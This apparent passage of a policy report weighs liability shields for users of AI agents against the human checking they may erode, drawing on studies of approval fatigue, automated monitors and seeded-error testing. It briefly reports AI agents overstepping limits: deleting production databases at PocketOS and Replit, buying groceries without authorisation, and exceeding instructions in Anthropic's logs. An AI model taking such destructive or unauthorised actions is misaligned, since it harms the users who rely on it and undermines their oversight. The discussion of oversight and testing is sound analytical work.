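Users are also unlikely to stop looking altogether. People in the simulator often glanced up from their magazines without being asked to, and some seemed bothered by feeling less aware during absorbing activities. They may have glanced up because the car was unfamiliar, and might do so less as they come to trust it. But users would still have a reason to look up, whatever the law says, because their own safety is at stake.

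The British model suits driving better than office work. A car can often detect that it is about to leave the motorway or that its sensors have stopped working. The phone company's agent may have no sign that it has picked the wrong customer's account. If the law let the company's reviewer wait for an alert, as the Act lets a user-in-charge wait for the alarm, she would be well protected against the errors the agent flags but might never look for the others. Before copying the British rule, lawmakers would need to know what share of its serious errors an agent can detect. If that share is low, even the German duty to notice the obvious would help little, because a wrong account number isn't obvious to a reviewer who isn't looking.

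## Check how people supervise AI agents now

Unlike a user-in-charge, who can wait for an alarm, people who use AI agents mostly have to decide for themselves when to look. Researchers and AI companies have begun to measure how they do this. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who took up agents early. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the almost one million agent actions sampled. None of this research varied who pays for an agent's mistakes, so it cannot show what a liability shield would do. It does show how much checking people do now, which a shield could reduce, and how much of that checking is voluntary.

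### Four ways to supervise an agent

The phone company's reviewer reads edits after the agent has made them, but she could also supervise it in other ways.

| Form of supervision | What the reviewer does | What vigilance means |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | Clicks yes or no before each edit | Refusing the harmful edits |
| Watching a run | Follows the agent's log as it works | Noticing trouble in time to stop it |
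| Reviewing the result | Reads the edits once the agent has finished | Finding the wrong ones while she can still undo them |
| Setting limits in advance | Agrees a plan, or bars the agent from closing lines | Foreseeing what could go wrong, and revising the limits when something does |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The researchers, who worked for Microsoft, held the interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked there too. The developers talked most about reviewing results. They rarely watched an agent at work, because they usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

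They differed most in how they set limits. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had barely changed the default settings. Many also planned the work with the agent beforehand, partly to avoid reviewing and repairing a bad result.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that agents make this advance work essential. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. Delegating would save her little time if she approved every reply, but she could miss a breach of confidence if she only looked at monthly totals. They propose that she write down rules and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and revise both after inspecting what it did.

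Setting limits does not require anyone to stay alert for hours, so the problems Bainbridge found in control rooms matter less. A user can set them when she is rested, and doing so leaves a record. Liability should therefore affect how carefully people set limits more than how well they concentrate.

### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company blames *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

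A high approval rate does not prove anyone is careless. If 99 of the phone company agent's 100 edits are right, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they don't approve everything. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather build the program another way.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

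Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had about as little to lose as a user with complete immunity and no reputation at stake. Developers who would be held responsible for the damage might refuse more often, but the experiment did not include such a group.

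If real users are no better, however, a liability shield can do little further damage at this point. When people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, 86.4% get through, and if they stopped none, the number getting through would rise by only 16%.

Anthropic ran the experiment to make a case for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which method to use and may have chosen differently for risky projects.

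The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, which means many users are being asked to approve fewer actions, regardless of who is liable.

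### Switching the questions off

Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests themselves. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

These are deliberate choices, unlike lapses of attention, and liability might change them, since a user who expects to pay for a deleted database has a reason to leave the questions on. But even fully liable users have a reason to turn the questions off, because they keep interrupting their work.

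In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

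That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop caring. But the interruptions don't show that these users catch as many errors as before. Someone who has turned off the questions can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some increase in interruptions is almost automatic. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of work steps alone.

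Heavy users may also have trusted the agent more than other users did from their first week. The study covered people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day.

People supervised complex work less closely than simple work. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them. But only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a user who could identify those in advance would have far less to check. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review done outside its own systems.

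### Reviewing finished work

When the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied reviewed an agent's code, they often substituted an easier check, such as reading the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, or taking passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also skimmed. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these habits as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read, not as laziness.

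The developers adjusted their checking to the stakes. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Another read and approved every line of serious code because colleagues in meetings rely on him to know exactly how it works. As with the phone company's Friday meetings, the pressure comes from having to answer to particular people soon. It has little to do with lawsuits, so a liability shield alone would not remove it.

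*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether checking declines over time, which interviews can't show. It covered 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. All 400 reviewers had reviewed such code at least ten times. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

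Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust does, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But reviewers comment mostly on faults, so they would write fewer comments on code with fewer faults even if they read every line. The study did not measure the code's quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the agents received updates during that year.

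Two of their other findings do suggest that reviewers approved more of the agents' code out of habit, not because the agents had improved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Approval of agents' code also tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, whereas better agents should have affected all reviewers at about the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Planting errors in the agents' code would have settled whether reviewers were checking it less carefully.

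### How often checking saves time

Some checking pays for itself even if the user never has to compensate anyone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate when an agent should pause so that the user spends as little time as possible on a task. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$, and the agent will next pause after step $j$. The expected time still to come is

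$$T(i,j) = t + P\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\,\bigl(F_m + R_m + T^*(m-1)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the time the check takes, and $P$ is the chance that every step since the last check was right. If they were all right, only the rest of the task remains, which takes time $T^*(j)$ with the best choice of later checks. $Q_m$ is the chance that the first error came at step $m$. After such an error, the user spends time $F_m$ finding and explaining it, the agent spends time $R_m$ redoing the work, and the task resumes from the last correct step. A computer works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to pause.

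Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The recommended pauses cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229. With the pauses, tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, but 4.5% more when it came late. Of the 48, 39 preferred the pauses.

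The model assumes that the user recognises an error whenever she checks and that redoing the work fully fixes it. No error reaches a customer in the model, so the user's only reason to check is to save her own time, and a liability shield wouldn't change that reason. The model doesn't cover a wrong bill that the phone company never has to redo because the customer never notices it.

This reason to check also weakens as agents improve. At 91% accuracy per step, the figure Zhou and colleagues used for image editing, an agent completes 16 steps without an error only 22% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 98% of the time, and most pauses to check would waste the user's time. Liability would then matter more, because the remaining reason to check would be the harm rare errors do to other people.

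A pause is useful only if the user recognises what is wrong. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took problematic actions less often when people supervised them through a plan, but those people were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they realised their judgement was needed. Greater liability might make users look harder, but it would not help them recognise when to intervene. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that builders have to design the means of oversight deliberately, because putting a person in the loop does not by itself provide them.

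### What supervising does to the supervisor

Supervising AI agents may also make people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people tire of approving one request after another and lose the skill to judge work they leave to agents. They also warn that careless feedback could make the next AI system worse, because companies often train these systems on human feedback.

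This position paper reports no new measurements. It relies partly on the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote, and some of its evidence on fading skills comes from tasks very different from catching a wrong refund, such as writing essays. Still, its central claim fits what Bainbridge saw in factories four decades ago.

If the claim is right, the phone company's reviewer will get worse at her job even while the company is fully liable. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses. She can't arrange most of that herself, but a company that pays for missed errors has a reason to. A liability shield could remove that reason, and the effect might not show until her skills had faded.

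### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers are a useful comparison because they are personally responsible for what they file, whatever software they used. A court can fine them, and a professional regulator can end their careers. Yet many have filed documents that cite cases an AI system invented.

Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher and law lecturer, keeps a public database of decisions about legal filings that contain AI hallucinations. Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Earlier counts come from Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the web page *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

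| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | About 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list includes both lawyers and people who represented themselves. Stanford CIS left the second group out of its analysis of American lawyers. People who represent themselves can lose their case or have to pay costs, but they don't have a law licence that could be taken away.

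The sanctions vary widely. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the American case that made the problem famous in 2023, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's database lists two decisions from November 2025. In one, a British tribunal referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator over one invented case and four misrepresented ones, which could prove harsher than a fine. In the other, the Canadian tribunal that had decided the Air Canada case found that a lawyer had cited a statute that did not exist, and Charlotin records only that the tribunal declined to consider the statute.

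Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had hoped that publicity about an early case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. The rising count doesn't establish that publicity and punishment have failed, because it doesn't account for how many documents lawyers file with AI's help. Suppose they file 100,000 such documents one year, and 500 contain an invented case. If they file a million the next year and 2,000 do, the count quadruples, but the share of bad filings falls from 0.5% to 0.2%.

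Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented material, which would raise the count even if lawyers were more careful. The steadier pace since June therefore does not prove that sanctions have begun to work. Even a reliable rate would not show whether sanctions deter lawyers, because the tools change too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false content in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up documents before they respond. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare similar lawyers who used similar tools but faced different penalties.

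The cases do show that full personal liability fails to make everybody check. This is a bigger problem for supporters of liability than the pilots' missed callouts. A pilot has to stay alert for something that may happen at any moment, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, whenever she chooses, and usually get a clear answer. Penalties should be good at encouraging that kind of check. They may well be, but the database can't show it because lawyers who look up every citation never appear there.

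### When the agent harms its own user

In April 2026, PocketOS Software's coding agent deleted the company's production databases, which held the live records its business ran on. Here the main victim was the company using the agent, so it had a strong reason to be careful under any liability rule. The incident shows that self-interest does not always prevent a disaster, as the Key Largo crash showed for drivers.

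PocketOS was not an isolated case. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that erased databases, and Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database. Limiting what an agent can access and keeping backups out of its reach would protect against such actions better than a more attentive reviewer would.

### How supervising an agent differs from driving

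An AI agent often has no alarm to tell its supervisor when to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when a system fails or reaches its limits from detecting errors in what it does. The Level 3 driver mainly takes over, while the phone company's reviewer mainly looks for errors. Agents do sometimes ask for help, and on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But an agent gives no warning of an error it has not detected. Without an alarm, the reviewer checks only if she or her employer has decided that she should, so liability has more influence over whether she checks, though not over whether she spots the error.

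Reviewers also take longer than drivers to discover their mistakes. A driver who drifts out of her lane usually finds out within seconds, while a reviewer who misses a wrong address may not find out until a bill goes missing weeks later. This delay weakens liability's effect on the reviewer's behaviour, because she gets no prompt correction and any lawsuit would come even later. But the reviewer has no fear of a crash to keep her careful, so even a weak legal threat may be a large part of her reason to check.

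Unlike a driver, who controls one car, a reviewer may supervise ten agents. If each agent makes 200 edits a day, she has about 14 seconds to review each edit in an eight-hour day, compared with nearly two and a half minutes if she had only one agent. Penalties can't give her more time, so liability is less able to change what she does than what her managers do, because they decide how many agents she supervises.

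Finally, unlike a driver in traffic, the reviewer can usually stop the work while she thinks or asks a colleague. Liability can therefore do more to improve her checking, because she can respond to a stronger incentive by taking longer instead of concentrating harder. Taking longer delays the company's work, so the company may prefer to let the agent carry on. A pause protects a customer or a database only if the agent has to wait before it acts.

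## Write a shield that keeps the checking that matters, and test it

A company has a reason to make its agent wait for a human if skipping that step would lose the company its liability shield. The terms of a shield can therefore preserve checks that an unconditional shield would discourage. Whom the shield protects also matters, because the company that sets up an agent and the employee who watches it control different parts of the risk.

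### The case for protecting the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it, while the technology keeps its reputation. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One example is the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, in which part of a nuclear reactor's core melted. Operators had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. A clogged pipe that helped set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor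 running.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. The phone company's reviewer may likewise be less likely to be made a scapegoat for wrong bills that come to light slowly than for a database that disappears overnight.

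Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but one can influence the other. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people to judge a crash in which a partly automated car had suddenly told its driver to take over. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame the driver less for that reason. They rated the driver's responsibility about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. A driver whose mind had wandered received about as much blame as one who had chosen to read the news. Jurors hear far more evidence than these participants did, and the Miami jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. Even so, people who reason this way would judge harshly a reviewer who missed one wrong edit at the end of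 a long day.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and often override good advice. The policies can also legitimise flawed systems, because officials can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green would ban police facial recognition. He would have officials improve or stop using any other algorithm that they cannot trust without frequent human corrections.

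These are good reasons to protect the phone company's reviewer but poor reasons to protect the company itself, which resembles the managers at Three Mile Island more than the operators. The company chose the agent, let it close lines and set the length of the reviewer's queue. Green's argument also counts against any shield whose only condition is that a human reviewed the agent's work. Under such a shield, a company could install an unreliable agent, pay someone to click "approve" and still be protected.

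The self-employed bookkeeper is a harder case, because she is the nearest human and also chose the task. She cannot change how often her agent misreads a tax rate, but she can require her approval before it files a return. Users who choose the task and the permissions can control much of the risk without staying alert for hours.

That control has limits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his authorisation. Fowler had logged the agent in to his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details, but OpenAI's safeguard to make the agent ask before buying anything had failed. A reasonable shield would protect a user who relied on that safeguard, but not one who switched it off.

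### Which harms and which users to cover

A shield that covered everything an agent did would be simple, and small firms would know their liability. It would also excuse the bookkeeper for letting her agent file returns she had never seen. A narrower shield could cover only errors an agent makes within sensible limits. It would protect the phone company if its agent picked the wrong account for an address change, but not if the company had let the agent close lines without confirmation. Courts would have to decide which limits were sensible, unless the shield listed them.

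A shield for users of AI agents could also depend on the severity of the harm, as American no-fault laws for drivers do. It could cover a wrong bill but not the death of a patient whose medical alarm depended on the phone line. The company would still have a reason to check the edits that could do the most damage. However, a small firm most wants protection from a single ruinous claim, and insurance would suit it better than immunity because the victim would still receive compensation.

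Lawmakers can also limit who loses the right to sue. Haykel discusses immunity for developers that blocks claims only by people who have a contract with them. A similar immunity for users would protect the phone company from claims by customers who had agreed to deal with its agent, but not from claims by a stranger whose bank account the agent had debited. This is easy to defend if customers can ask for a human instead. It is harder to defend if every phone company uses agents and hides the consent in its terms, because customers have then hardly agreed to it.

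Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes tying liability to control. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users remain mostly liable at the two lowest levels, and responsibility shifts towards developers as autonomy increases. This works fairly well for cars, where the manufacturer decides what the car can do, but users often decide what an AI agent can do. Many Claude Code users already turn off permission requests, and a shield that grew with autonomy would give them another reason to do so. To avoid this, the law would have to base liability on the autonomy that the user could not reduce, rather than the level the user selected.

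Employees need a different rule. A statute could stop the phone company from making its reviewer pay for errors that she did not cause deliberately or recklessly. The company would still be liable to its customers, so it would still have a reason to organise the work well. The rule should leave managers free to ask her every Friday to explain her decisions, since having to explain them may help her check.

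### Duties that a user can meet and prove

If a shield protected only users who "stay vigilant", a court would have to decide after an error whether the reviewer was alert when she approved one edit among thousands. She could not have stayed fully alert all day, and she could not prove that she was alert at that moment.

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind on suppliers of high-risk systems, which probably do not include the phone company's agent. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Suppliers must also enable the people in charge of oversight "to remain aware" of automation bias.

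Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness is an internal state and that a single decision rarely proves automation bias. A reviewer who approves a wrong edit may have trusted the agent too much or misread a number. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to examine many of her decisions or run an expensive experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts, who could examine her working conditions and check the time stamps for signs of lapsed attention.

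Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the firm that uses the system controls workload and training. A supplier might treat its duty as merely printing a warning. A warning could help, since explaining how automated aids go wrong improved people's checking in two of the accountability experiments, but it would not reduce anyone's workload. They conclude that the firm using the system should share the duty as far as it controls the causes.

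Article 14 also contains a duty that is much easier to prove. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can find out whether two people confirmed the match. But the second person may not help, since adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulated cockpit. Drafters should therefore choose duties that are useful as well as provable.

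Many of the user's own duties under the Act are observable. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education, and on 2 August 2028 for those in certain regulated products, according to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight and that firms need a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

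For the phone company, a shield could require the following:

| Duty | Proof | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agent from closing a line until a person confirms | Permission settings and a history of changes to them | Whether the person read the request |
| Keep logs of every edit for at least six months | The logs | Whether anyone used them |
| Respond to the agent's alerts within one working day | Times of alerts and responses | Whether the response was sensible |
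| Let an independent tester plant errors | The tester's results | Whether reviewers catch errors unlike the planted ones |

Permissions deserve the most weight. Sterz and colleagues argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the right intentions. Liability mainly affects intentions, whereas a duty to confirm closures before they take effect gives the reviewer the power to prevent harm. A short list of risky actions also demands less of her attention than a stream of 200 edits.

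A fixed list of duties may lead users to do only what it requires, much as people in the experiments focused on whatever they expected to answer for. The list may also become outdated when the agent gains new abilities. Lawmakers could leave the details to a technical standard that experts revise regularly, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

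Someone also has to verify compliance. Haykel describes a California bill, SB 813, under which private bodies would certify AI developers, giving them a defence against some lawsuits. These bodies would need paying clients, so they might compete by being lenient. Whoever certifies users of AI agents would have the same incentive. An insurer that pays for missed errors has more reason to be strict, though it also wants to keep its customers.

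### How much of each loss to leave with the user

A deductible leaves the user with something to lose while protecting her from ruin. The £100 excess in Britain's payment-fraud rule is an example. Drafters can work out roughly how large a deductible must be to make checking worthwhile. If a check costs $c$, the agent errs with probability $p$, a check catches a share $d$ of the errors, and a share $q$ of missed errors leads to a claim, the user needs to pay at least

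$$D = \frac{c}{p \times d \times q}$$

on each claim. This assumes that the user loses nothing else from an error. At the phone company, a check costs $2, one edit in 100 is wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If every missed error leads to a claim, a $250 deductible is enough. If the agent improves to one error in 500, the figure rises to $1,250.

The deductible fails when errors stay hidden. If only one missed error in 50 leads to a claim, the deductible would have to be $12,500, far more than the $1,000 of harm each error does. An annual limit on the user's payments also weakens the incentive, because a user who reaches the limit in June pays nothing for further errors until January. And a bookkeeper with little money may be unable to pay any deductible large enough to influence her.

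To encourage firms to check for hidden errors, an insurer could charge more to those that miss too many errors planted by a tester. They would pay within weeks, even if no customer ever complained. Tesla drivers adapted to the threat of a lockout, which suggests that a small, prompt penalty can change behaviour, but also that firms would learn to recognise the test.

### When protection should end

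A British user-in-charge can become liable again once the time to take over runs out. Similarly, a user's shield for an AI agent's action could end if the user ignores an alert about that action. Interface suggests "handoff" points of this kind, where a prompt returns responsibility to a user who is able to intervene. The user gets a clear deadline and does not have to watch continuously.

But a vendor that can shift liability by sending an alert has a reason to send alerts about everything. The reviewer would soon approve them without reading them, just as users of coding agents approve most permission requests. An alert should shift liability only if it identifies the suspect action and pauses it.

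Alerts do not help with errors that the agent fails to detect. For those errors, drafters could treat every written customer complaint as notice that ends protection, whether or not anyone at the company read it. This would be easier than ending protection when the user *should have known* of a fault, which would bring back the argument over vigilance. If protection ended only when the user *knew* of a fault, a company would be safer if it never looked at its logs.

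The drafter must also decide how much protection a user loses for breaking a duty. Losing all of it would strongly deter breaches, but one missing log could then bankrupt a careful firm. Losing it only for harm that the breach contributed to is fairer but harder to apply, because someone has to prove the link. The user could bear that burden, since it holds most of the records.

Finally, a shield can expire after, say, three years unless tests show that it has not increased harm. Insurers and small firms would dislike the uncertainty, but agents are changing so fast that permanent immunity might outlast the agents that justified it.

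### Who pays instead

If nobody takes over the user's liability, the victim bears the loss. Residual liability would pass the loss to the vendor, but only if the user had taken due care. That helps little if the vendor is insolvent, so drafters could require vendors to carry insurance.

The victim should not have to wait while the user and the vendor argue. Interface points to British law on automated vehicles, under which an insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from the party best placed to prevent the harm. A public or industry fund could do the same. Haykel warns that developers can become careless if such a fund pays out of a common pool, and that nobody has enough data on agents' failures to set the contributions accurately. The American oil spill fund partly avoids the first problem by seeking repayment from whoever caused the spill.

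Users who suffer losses themselves need one more protection. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who was even 1% at fault generally can't recover anything. A firm there whose agent deletes its database could lose its whole claim against the vendor because it carelessly granted one permission. The shield could state that a user who met the listed duties is not considered at fault.

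### Plant errors and stagger the start

Nobody can tell from a shield's wording how users will respond to it. The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all of the agents' work and measure the share that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers catch.

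The reviewer's catch rate is worth measuring separately from the monitor's. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 seeded errors and the reviewer catches half of the other 20, so 10 get through. If a shield lowers the reviewer's catch rate to 40%, 12 get through. The combined catch rate falls only from 90% to 88%, but harm rises by a fifth.

Laux and Ruschemeier note that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the right decision. Seeded errors also deal with this difficulty, because a tester who swaps two account numbers knows which is correct. The method works less well for matters of judgement. If a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, people can disagree about whether that is unfair, so a tester could not plant it as a clear error.

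To find out what the shield changes, a vendor could randomly assign firms to three groups and offer each group its indemnity at a different time, perhaps a year apart. Every firm would receive seeded errors throughout. The tester could then compare firms that have the indemnity with firms still waiting for it, while the agent improves for both. The gaps need to be long because managers may take months to cut review hours. Firms that know their starting date may also cut those hours early, which would hide part of the effect.

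If the reviewer misses a seeded error, software must undo it before it reaches a customer. Seeded errors should also be rare. At 200 edits a day and one real error in 100, a reviewer sees about 20 real errors in ten working days. Adding ten seeded errors in that time would raise the error rate by half and might keep her unusually alert, so it would be better to spread them over three months. Her managers should not see her individual results during the trial. If they did, the test would create new accountability, which might hide the effect of losing the old accountability.

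To detect a fall in the catch rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

seeded errors, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For a fall from 60% to 50%, that is about 390. The formula treats every error as independent, but a careful reviewer tends to catch many and a careless one few. With $m$ errors per reviewer and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the tester must multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 740 errors and 74 reviewers.

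Assigning the indemnity to whole firms again raises the number of errors needed, because colleagues share managers and workloads. If each firm has five reviewers with ten seeded errors each, and the average correlation between errors in the same firm is 0.05, each group needs about 1,340 errors, or 27 firms.

Even that trial could miss an effect that matters. Evidence from earlier liability reforms suggests that a partial shield might lower a reviewer's catch rate from 75% to 71%, which would increase harm by about 15%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,930 errors in each group if the results were independent, and about 3,700 if each reviewer checked ten errors and results from the same reviewer had a correlation of 0.1. The vendor and the tester should therefore agree in advance on the largest drop they would accept, and call the shield safe only if the results rule out a larger one.

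### Count harm as well as catches

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A catch rate alone can mislead in either direction. Suppose the phone company's agent makes 1,000 edits a week, ten of them wrong, and the reviewer misses four. After the shield takes effect, the company buys a better agent that makes half as many mistakes, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 50%. Errors reaching customers still fall from four to 2.5 per 1,000 edits. But if the company also doubles the agent's workload, five errors a week get through, one more than before. Customers may still be better off if the clerks who used to make the extra edits erred more often than the agent does.

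A tester should therefore record how much work the company delegates, and have independent auditors examine a random sample of edits weeks later. Complaints and refunds are easier to count but miss errors that customers don't notice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes measuring the delay between an agent's action and the human fix, split into the time it takes for a monitor to flag the action, a person to review it and someone to correct it. If that delay grows from an hour to a week, each error may do more harm even if the reviewer catches as many as before.

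The tester should also count the correct edits that reviewers reject. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make people distrust sound output. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error but also blocks every correct address change.

### Signs that a shield is failing

Between tests, the company's ordinary records can give some warning. None of the following changes proves that a shield has made anyone careless, because each can have an innocent explanation.

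| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approvals | Reviewers know the work better, or the edits are simpler | Plant errors and see whether the faster reviewers still catch them |
| Fewer rejections | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Audit a random sample of approved edits |
| Wider permissions | The agent has done well on smaller tasks | Ask whether anyone tested it on the new tasks first |
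| Flawless paperwork | The company is well organised | Compare recorded checks with log-in times and screen activity |

Wider permissions may be the earliest sign of eroding vigilance, because a manager can change a setting on the day the shield takes effect, but a reviewer's habits change more slowly. Wider permissions can also do the most damage. A company that lets its agent close lines without confirmation has removed a check on its most harmful errors, even if its reviewer is as careful as before.

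A shield that depends on records gives companies a reason to produce records, whether or not anyone does the checking. Bainbridge's plant operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were, and a reviewer can tick a box beside an edit she has not opened. Some records are plainly false, such as 200 checks with identical comments, all entered the afternoon before an insurer's visit. The penalty for false records should be harsher than for missing ones, because otherwise the easiest way to keep the shield would be to fake the checks. A company that admits it skipped a check might lose protection only for the errors that the check could have caught, while one that invents a check could lose it for the whole period.
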